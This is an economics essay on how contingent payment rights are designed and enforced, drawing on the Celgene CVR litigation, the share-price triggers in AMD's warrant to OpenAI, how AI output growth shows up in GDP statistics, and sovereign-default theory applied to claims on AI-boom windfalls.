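The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought its competitor Celgene in November 2019 for $80.3 billion. For each Celgene share, shareholders received $50, one Bristol-Myers share and one contingent value right. Such a right pays only if specified events occur, which can help in takeovers when the two sides disagree about how much an unfinished product is worth.

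Each right would have paid $9 if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved all three of these drugs by their deadlines.

| Drug | Deadline | FDA approval |
|---|---|---|
| Zeposia, for multiple sclerosis | 31 December 2020 | March 2020 |
| Breyanzi, for lymphoma | 31 December 2020 | 5 February 2021 |
| Abecma, for multiple myeloma | 31 March 2021 | 26 March 2021 |

Breyanzi's approval came 36 days late, so Bristol-Myers owed nothing, even though it met the other two deadlines. If all three drugs had been approved on time, it would have owed more than $6 billion, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026). Requiring three approvals made the right riskier than it may have seemed. If each drug had a 90% chance of meeting its deadline, and the chances were independent, the right had only a 73% chance of paying.

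The contract required Bristol-Myers to use "Diligent Efforts" to get the approvals in time. The trustee for the holders claims it did not. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Must Face $6.4 Billion Suit Over Celgene CVRs* (2022), the lawsuit alleged that the company failed to follow industry standards in seeking approval for Breyanzi because it wanted to avoid the payment.

Bristol-Myers had a motive to miss the deadline. If Breyanzi could earn $1 billion a year, a delay of 36 days would cost about $100 million in sales, while missing the deadline saved the company about $6.4 billion. But the delay also has a possible innocent explanation, because the FDA postponed its decision in November 2020 after pandemic travel restrictions prevented it from inspecting a factory in Texas. The holders have to show that Bristol-Myers would have met the deadline if it had made the effort it promised,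 which is much harder than showing that it benefited from the delay.

### Five years of argument about the trustee

Most of the litigation has been about who could sue. The contract gave that job to the trustee, which was initially Equiniti Trust Company. Three weeks before the Breyanzi deadline, one of the largest investors publicly pointed out that Equiniti was affiliated with Bristol-Myers and urged other investors to replace it with UMB Bank. The owners of more than half the rights agreed. Bristol-Myers announced the change on 4 January 2021, and UMB sued in June.

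Almost two and a half years into the lawsuit, Bristol-Myers argued that UMB had never properly become trustee. Under the contract, only a majority of "Holders" could replace the trustee, and a holder was the person named in the official register. For more than 99% of the rights, the registered holder was the Depository Trust Company, which keeps securities in central custody for their actual owners. The investors had signed the documents themselves when they should have instructed the depository to sign.

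Judge Jesse Furman accepted this argument and dismissed the case in September 2024, calling the mistake an "inexplicable failure" (Claims Journal, 2024). The law firm Seward & Kissel noted that other trustees had commonly relied on the consent of the actual owners, so the ruling also threatened other cases. UMB filed a second lawsuit six weeks later, and by then the claim was for $6.7 billion, according to Claims Journal.

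The appeals court overturned the dismissal on 13 August 2026. Equiniti had told Bristol-Myers at the time that none of the investors who signed were registered holders. Bristol-Myers still asked for proof that they owned a majority of the rights, accepted that proof, announced the new trustee and dealt with it for years. The court held that, because of this conduct, Bristol-Myers could not object later. The ruling seems clearly right, since the registration rule exists to confirm that the owners support a change, and nobody doubted that they did.

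UMB now has two lawsuits over the same missed payment. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reported that in the newer one, Furman allowed a claim that Bristol-Myers acted in bad faith by removing the rights from the stock exchange. Furman refused to reconsider that decision in May 2026. The filing list on UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights* also shows that Equiniti has brought its own claims against Bristol-Myers. By late October 2026, almost six years after the deadline, no court had decided whether Bristol-Myers made diligent efforts.

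A breach counts as a default only after the company has received notice of it, and Bristol-Myers also argues that the notice arrived after the missed deadline had already ended the contract. Furman rejected this argument in 2022, and the appeals court said it had no power to review that ruling yet. If Bristol-Myers eventually won on this point, holders might be unable to sue an issuer for missing a deadline that ends the contract, unless they had sent notice before the deadline passed.

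Investors who sued without relying on the trustee have lost. Furman ruled in May 2026 that Travis Rhodes, a former Celgene shareholder, had no right to enforce the contract (Bloomberg Law, *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights*, 2026). Other investors sued for securities fraud and lost on appeal in 2025 because they had not adequately alleged that Bristol-Myers meant to deceive them (Bloomberg Law, *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout Suit on Appeal*). OpenAI avoids these problems because it is the only holder of its AMD warrant and can sue without a trustee or other holders' votes.

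### Triggers that the issuer can influence

AMD's share price is a better trigger than Celgene's milestones because investors set it by trading, and the issuer normally wants it to rise. If AMD held its price at $590 to avoid giving OpenAI the last sixth of the shares, its existing owners would lose about $16 billion on their own stock, roughly what those withheld shares would be worth. With Celgene's milestones, Bristol-Myers controlled much of the work that the FDA had to review. An issuer in that position can easily miss a deadline, though it can hardly fake an approval.

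The advantage of a share price is smaller when a deadline is close. Suppose AMD's shares trade at $590 in September 2030 and the company has good news to announce. If AMD waits until the warrant has expired, its shareholders lose almost nothing, because the price can rise a few weeks later, but OpenAI loses all the shares that depended on the $600 target. Securities law forbids AMD to mislead investors, but companies often have some choice about when to announce a new product or contract. Testing the highest three-month average price during the warrant's life would make it harder to avoid the payout this way than testing the price on the last day.

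Share splits could cause a bigger problem. If AMD split each $590 share into two, each new share would be worth $295. The warrant would cover twice as many shares, but the published clauses do not halve the $600 target. The unpublished schedule may do so, since any competent negotiator for OpenAI would have insisted on it. If it does not, AMD's value would have to roughly double after a routine split before the last shares vested.

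A company can also lower its share price by giving assets to its shareholders. Suppose AMD's shares trade at $550 and it gives shareholders a separate company worth $110 a share. The price falls to $440, and the warrant grows from 160 million shares to 200 million. But the price now has to rise 36%, instead of 9%, to reach the $600 target, so OpenAI could receive more shares but is less likely to receive them. The hidden schedule may lower the target here too.

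OpenAI's main defence against such moves is a clause that forbids AMD from avoiding its obligations through a reorganisation, a transfer of assets or any other voluntary action. The clause would help against an obvious trick, but less so if AMD had a plausible business reason for splitting its shares or separating a division. OpenAI would then have to argue about AMD's purpose, much as the Celgene holders have to argue about effort.

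If AMD's shares were delisted, the warrant provides other ways to value them when OpenAI exercises it, the last being a valuation by an independent appraiser whom both companies choose. It is unclear from the public text whether those values would also count towards the price targets. In the Celgene case, Bristol-Myers delisted the rights themselves. This could not affect the FDA's decision, but holders lost the public market for their rights.

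Like the Celgene right, AMD's warrant has milestones that the issuer has to meet, since AMD must deliver the chips before the first shares vest. The milestones have worked better for OpenAI so far because AMD would lose sales by delivering late and would save little, with four years left before the warrant expires. Bristol-Myers could save more than $6 billion by being a day late. The issuer's gain from missing the trigger therefore matters more than whether the trigger is a share price or a milestone. A claim that paid the public only if an AI company built a certain system by 2035 would have the same weakness as the Celgene right, since the company could finish the system in January 2036.

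Splitting the payment would have reduced the problem. If each Celgene drug had carried its own $3 payment, the holders would have received $6, and Bristol-Myers would have saved only about $2 billion by missing the Breyanzi deadline. A payment that shrank by 1% for each day of delay would have left the holders with $5.76, but Bristol-Myers would still have saved $64 million a day, far more than it lost in sales. Bristol-Myers would have gained nothing from a short delay if it had owed the full $9, plus interest, whenever the last approval arrived. The contract could still have set a final deadline several years later, because delaying approval that long would have cost Bristol-Myers much more in lost sales.

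## What explosive growth would do to the trigger and to the payer

Economic growth is harder to verify than a share price or a drug approval, especially when one part of the economy grows far faster than the rest. Holders of a security tied to explosive growth could therefore go unpaid even if the growth happened, because the official figures might not show that it had reached the trigger. They could also go unpaid because the payer had become so rich that nobody could make it pay.

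### One boom, several growth rates

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion of goods and services a year, including $10 billion of computing. In one year, the quantity of computing rises tenfold and its price falls by 90%, while everything else stays the same. People still spend $10 billion on computing, so output in current prices is still $100 billion.

As in the earlier example of phones and wheat, real growth depends on the choice of prices. At the old prices, this year's computing is worth $100 billion, so output rises from $100 billion to $190 billion. At the new prices, last year's computing was worth only $1 billion, so output rises from $91 billion to $100 billion. The Fisher index is a compromise that multiplies the two results and takes the square root:

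√(1.90 × 1.099) = 1.445

The table shows what each method would mean for a claim that pays if growth exceeds 30%.

| Method | Growth | 30% trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 90% | Met |
| New prices | 9.9% | Missed |
| Fisher index, comparing the two years directly | 44.5% | Met |
| Fisher index, linking four quarterly comparisons | 27% | Missed |
| Current prices (nominal GDP) | 0% | Missed |

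The fourth row assumes that computing changes at the same rate in every quarter. Linking, or "chaining", updates the prices more often, so it values less of the new computing at the old high price. The US government calculates real GDP with a chained Fisher index. A contract that named the Fisher index but not the length of each link would still leave the outcome undetermined.

None of these answers is a mistake, but 9.9% would be closer to the experience of someone who spends most of their income on food and rent, since nine tenths of the economy has not changed. The gap here is 80 percentage points. Argentina's rebasing changed measured growth in 2013 by only about two points, and that was enough to lead to a billion-euro lawsuit.

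The choice of method could also ruin the payer. Tax revenue depends on money incomes, which have not risen in this example. Yet Ukraine's uncapped formula would have required a payment of about 2.5% of GDP if the statisticians used new prices, 16% with the direct Fisher comparison and 35% with old prices.

### How fast is AI output growing?

The example assumes agreement on what ten times as much computing means, but statisticians have to decide how much better this year's product is. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that the US price index for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, even though buyers were not paying three quarters less. The index tracked the price of a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model, which few people in 2018 would have wanted.

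AI models improve much faster than computers did, so these decisions matter more. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compared prices per token, the fragment of a word in which AI companies measure use, between January 2025 and July 2026. Prices fell about 7% a year for the same models, but about 40% a year after adjusting for the greater capability of newer models.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, instead tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance. After allowing for the longer answers that newer models give, they found that prices fell 94% a year. The next table applies these three rates to the same 145% annual rise in spending. The two papers cover different models and periods, so the choice of method explains only part of the difference.

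| Yearly fall in AI prices | Real growth in AI output |
|---|---|
| 7% | 163% |
| 40% | 308% |
| 94% | About 4,000% |

Korinek and McKelvey also estimated an "AI GDP" for the United States, which is the value of AI services and model training minus the electricity and labour they use. It reached about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. At 2023 prices, the same output was worth $31 trillion, roughly as much as annual US GDP. The estimate depends on bold assumptions, including that computing power is split equally between training models and running them.

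So far, this has had little effect on overall economic growth, because most AI output is an input to other products and GDP counts only final products. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI would have added at most four percentage points to US growth in 2025, even if every improvement in AI had carried over fully into final products. A 30% trigger on GDP is therefore in no danger of being met by accident today.

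They expect this to change if AI starts to replace workers on a large scale. Customers would then compare the price of AI with wages instead of with last year's AI, so its price might stop falling and its growth would show up in GDP, perhaps suddenly. Official methods may also change, and could do so several times before a contract signed now expires. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists several reasons why current statistics may understate AI's contribution, including free services and investment that companies record as a running cost. It also notes that the statistics leave out costs such as lost privacy.

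### Which trigger would work best?

A contract can avoid real GDP by using another measure, but every alternative has its own way of failing.

| Trigger | Who reports it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | National statisticians | Falling prices hide a boom, or inflation imitates one |
| A company's profit | The company and its auditors | The company spends the money before it becomes profit |
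| A share price | A stock exchange, or investors in a private funding round | The gains go to a different company |
| A company's market value | The same sources, plus a count of the shares | A merger or a sale of new shares raises it |
| Average wages | National statisticians | The average rises when low-paid workers lose their jobs |
| Profit as a share of world output | The company, and a body such as the World Bank | Several companies divide the gains |

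Nominal GDP was flat in the computing example, but a central bank that aimed for 2% inflation would try to keep overall prices from falling. If it hit that target, nominal GDP would rise slightly faster than real GDP, and the trigger would depend on monetary policy as well as on AI. In poorer countries, the greater risk is that inflation sets off the trigger without explosive growth. IMF staff found that in debt crises where output shrank, emerging economies' real GDP fell by 4.5% on average while their prices rose by 16%, so nominal GDP grew by about 11%.

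A company can legitimately lower its profit by spending more. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $500 billion, well above the Windfall Clause's first threshold of 0.1% of world output, or $120 billion. If it spends another $400 billion on research, its profit falls to $100 billion and it owes nothing. The research may be a sensible investment, so a charity would struggle to show that the company was avoiding payment. Market value is a better trigger in this respect, because investors still count the future profits that the research will bring. But two companies worth $3 trillion each could pass a $5 trillion trigger by merging, without making anyone richer.

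Wages are the natural trigger for a claim meant to protect workers, and governments have already linked debt to them. *Sovereign GDP-Linked Bonds* (2017), a note from the capital markets trade body ICMA, describes a wage-linked bond of about $1 billion that Uruguay issued in 2014. A state insurer bought the bond because the pensions it owed rose with earnings. But wage figures are prone to large revisions, according to the note. US statisticians, for example, changed one estimate of real pay growth in early 2016 from 4.6% to −0.4%.

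The average wage is a poor measure of job losses. If one worker earns $30,000 and another earns $90,000, the average is $60,000, but it rises to $90,000 if the first loses their job. Total pay as a share of GDP would fall, unless GDP fell by at least the same percentage. Total pay and GDP are both in current prices, so nobody has to estimate how much AI has improved since last year. A few AI engineers with enormous pay could still hide everyone else's losses, so the contract should leave out the top 1% of earners.

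I would not rely on a single measure, however good.

A contract could require two out of three measures, such as GDP growth, labour's share of output and the combined value of AI companies, to meet their thresholds. If each measure had a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, and the errors were independent, two or more would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the improvement would be smaller because the errors would be related, since a stock market bubble and a burst of inflation can happen at the same time.

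### Would the payer choose to pay?

Even when the trigger is clear, the payer still has to decide to pay. *Sovereign Debt Puzzles* (Bolton, Gulati and Panizza, 2022) describes the standard economic model, in which a government repays only if defaulting would leave it worse off than repaying. The same comparison applies to a government or company that owes money after an AI boom.

In the original version of the model, from 1981, the penalty for default is a lost reputation. A government that defaults can never borrow abroad again, so it can no longer use loans to protect its people's consumption in bad years. This is a weak threat. If a country's consumption varies by about 3% around its trend, then with logarithmic utility and an interest rate of 5%, removing that variation forever would be worth only about 1% of one year's consumption. A government with nothing else to lose would refuse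 to pay any larger debt.

Real governments borrow and repay far more than that, and Gelpern and Panizza (2022) find the same gap in poorer countries in *Enough Potential Repudiation*. Economists disagree about why. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009) reviewed the evidence in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* and concluded that governments mainly fear the damage a default does to their own economies. In *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt tested competing explanations on data from 1970 to 2015 and found that reputation and spillovers between countries mattered most. Both studies found only limited evidence that punishment from abroad makes governments repay.

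Lawsuits may be an exception. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) covers 158 cases that investors brought against 34 governments in the US and UK between 1976 and 2010. In years when creditors were suing and trying to seize assets, the governments' foreign borrowing fell almost to zero. Companies from the same countries could still borrow abroad, so a weak economy is a less likely explanation.

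This kind of pressure works only on a payer that wants to borrow. Argentina's warrant holders have some influence today because the government wants to borrow abroad again, but a government with ten times its former tax revenue might not need lenders. Korinek and McKelvey note that AI could shrink the wages that governments tax. But if tax revenue fell from 22% of output to 12% while output rose tenfold, the government would still collect more than five times as much as before.

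AI companies may need outside money for longer, because they have to pay for data centres while they compete. A company that refused to honour a claim during that time could lose investors to its rivals. But the largest payments would fall due just as the company had won and could fund itself from its profits, when losing investors would no longer be a threat.

Courts can still help if they can reach the payer's assets. Governments keep few assets abroad, and Panizza and colleagues note that the law usually protects central bank reserves. A government whose valuable assets are within creditors' reach may keep paying, as Venezuela did until mid-2017 despite shortages of food and medicine. Schumacher and colleagues cite press reports that it feared creditors would seize its oil shipments. An AI company has no sovereign immunity, and its data centres and bank accounts are mostly in countries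 with working courts. Courts should find it easier to force an AI company to pay than a government, unless the company can persuade its own government to change the law.

A very rich payer would lose little by paying, which weakens its reason to refuse, but its wealth would also make the fines and lost business from refusing easier to bear. Non-financial consequences, such as disgrace, would therefore matter more in its decision.

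Suppose a payer owes $100 billion. Refusing to pay would cost it $40 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and it would give up another $10 billion to avoid the disgrace. That total is less than the debt, so it refuses. If it becomes ten times richer and has logarithmic utility, it would give up $100 billion to avoid the same disgrace. Refusing now costs the equivalent of $140 billion, so it pays. But if the debt is a share of output and has also grown tenfold, the payer owes $1 trillion and refuses again. Greater wealth therefore makes a fixed payment more secure, but it does much less for a claim that grows with output.

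### Taking the decision away from the payer

Any remedy that makes payment more certain also raises the cost of granting the claim. In the earlier option example, a right to shares worth $100 today cost the company about $54. If the company had a one-in-five chance of escaping payment, the cost was about $43. Removing that chance adds about $11, all of which goes to the holder, but some remedies also have costs that benefit nobody.

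Placing shares in trust at the start adds little waste of this kind. A company issues the shares to an independent trustee, who delivers them to the holders if the trigger is met and returns them for cancellation if it is not. The company never has to decide whether to pay. The arrangement adds the trustee's fees and, if a founder supplies existing shares, prevents the founder from selling them for many years. The shares could still become worthless if the company moved its technology elsewhere. A trust that held shares in many companies would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to buy the shares.

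Automatic conversion has a similar effect. The company gives holders a special class of shares that convert into ordinary shares when the trigger is met, under rules in its charter. Holders would need a veto over changes to those rules. The main drawback is that the company could not renegotiate if an accident or a badly chosen statistic met the trigger, so new investors would probably pay less for their shares.

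Collateral is an asset that the holder can take if the payer defaults, and its cost depends heavily on which asset is used. The earlier claim to 1% of output after a tenfold boom would pay $100 billion but, with logarithmic utility, cost only $1 billion to give. If the government backed it with $100 billion of safe bonds that earned one percentage point less than its own borrowing cost, it would lose $1 billion every year, as much as the whole claim is worth. If it instead set aside $10 billion of shares that would also rise tenfold in the boom, the same one-point gap would cost $100 million a year.

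### Better data, fallbacks and caps

Allen & Overy's *London Term Sheet* (2017) is a model contract for GDP-linked bonds that the law firm drafted in a project led by the Bank of England. The interest and principal follow nominal GDP with a delay of about six months. Several of its terms would prevent problems that holders of GDP warrants have had, and would cost an honest issuer almost nothing. The government cannot call the bonds early, bonds it owns carry no votes, and holders of a fifth of the bonds can make the trustee demand repayment after a default.

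The term sheet also covers missing data. If the statistics office does not publish GDP, the central bank's figure is used. If that is missing too, the calculation uses the last published GDP plus 10%. This penalizes the issuer in ordinary times but benefits it in a long boom. After two years of 30% growth, output would be 69% higher, but a government that had stopped publishing at the start would owe payments on a rise of only 10%. Holders could demand early repayment, but the same substitute figure would determine the amount, and they would give up all payments tied to later growth. Adding 10% for every missing quarter would solve this at no cost to a government that kept publishing.

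The bond offers much less protection against a change of method. According to ICMA, older British inflation-linked bonds let holders demand early repayment if the Bank of England judged a change to the price index "materially detrimental" to them. Britain dropped this right from newer bonds because investors did not seem to need it. This is reassuring for ordinary inflation, but a change in how statisticians value AI could matter far more. A right to early repayment would also be expensive for the issuer, which might have to raise the money at short notice.

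Some investors wanted the IMF, the European Union's statistics office or an independent panel to check the GDP figures. The fees would be small compared with the sums at stake. But a panel can only apply the method it is given, so the contract should also specify the index and include a worked example with a large fall in prices. IMF staff suggest using figures from outside the country, such as the growth of its trading partners. Those figures would be hard to manipulate, but they would miss a boom that happened mostly in one country.

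A cap on payouts makes a claim cheaper to give and reduces the issuer's temptation to refuse payment, but a cap set at a fixed sum can defeat the claim's purpose. A yearly limit of 1% of GDP would grow with the economy, and the contract could carry any excess forward to later years instead of cancelling it. This costs the issuer more than an ordinary cap, but it prevents one strange year in the statistics from causing a sudden bill for 16% of GDP.

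### Claims that belong to everyone

The economist Robert Shiller has proposed a security with no trigger. Marginal Revolution's *Shiller on Trills* (2013) quotes his idea that governments should sell "trills", shares that each pay a trillionth of the country's GDP every year forever. His example of a yearly US dividend was $15.09. A government could retire trills only by buying them on the open market, so holders could refuse to sell, which the owners of Greece's warrants could not.

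With trills, only the level of GDP is open to dispute, and a government that pays every year would find it hard to stop unnoticed. But trills are much more expensive to give. With logarithmic utility and a 10% chance of a boom, a share of output that pays in every outcome costs ten times as much as the same share paid only in the boom. Trills also follow GDP in current prices, so the boom in the computing example would not raise the dividend.

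*The Case for Trills*, by Kamstra and Shiller, aims to give the people and their pension funds a stake in the nation's wealth. Wide domestic ownership could also make payment more likely. A government may gain votes by refusing to pay foreign hedge funds, but it will lose them by refusing to pay 50 million of its own citizens. This fits the finding that governments mainly fear the domestic consequences of default, though wide domestic ownership would do little to protect holders in other countries.

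As in Argentina, few small holders would go to court on their own, so the issuer would have to give a trustee money for lawsuits in advance. Many would also sell their claims early for a few dollars, so the hedge funds would own them when the boom came. The contract could forbid sales. Portugal, India and the UK have sold the public bonds that IMF staff list as non-tradeable. But holders who needed money before the boom would then be unable to turn their claims into cash.
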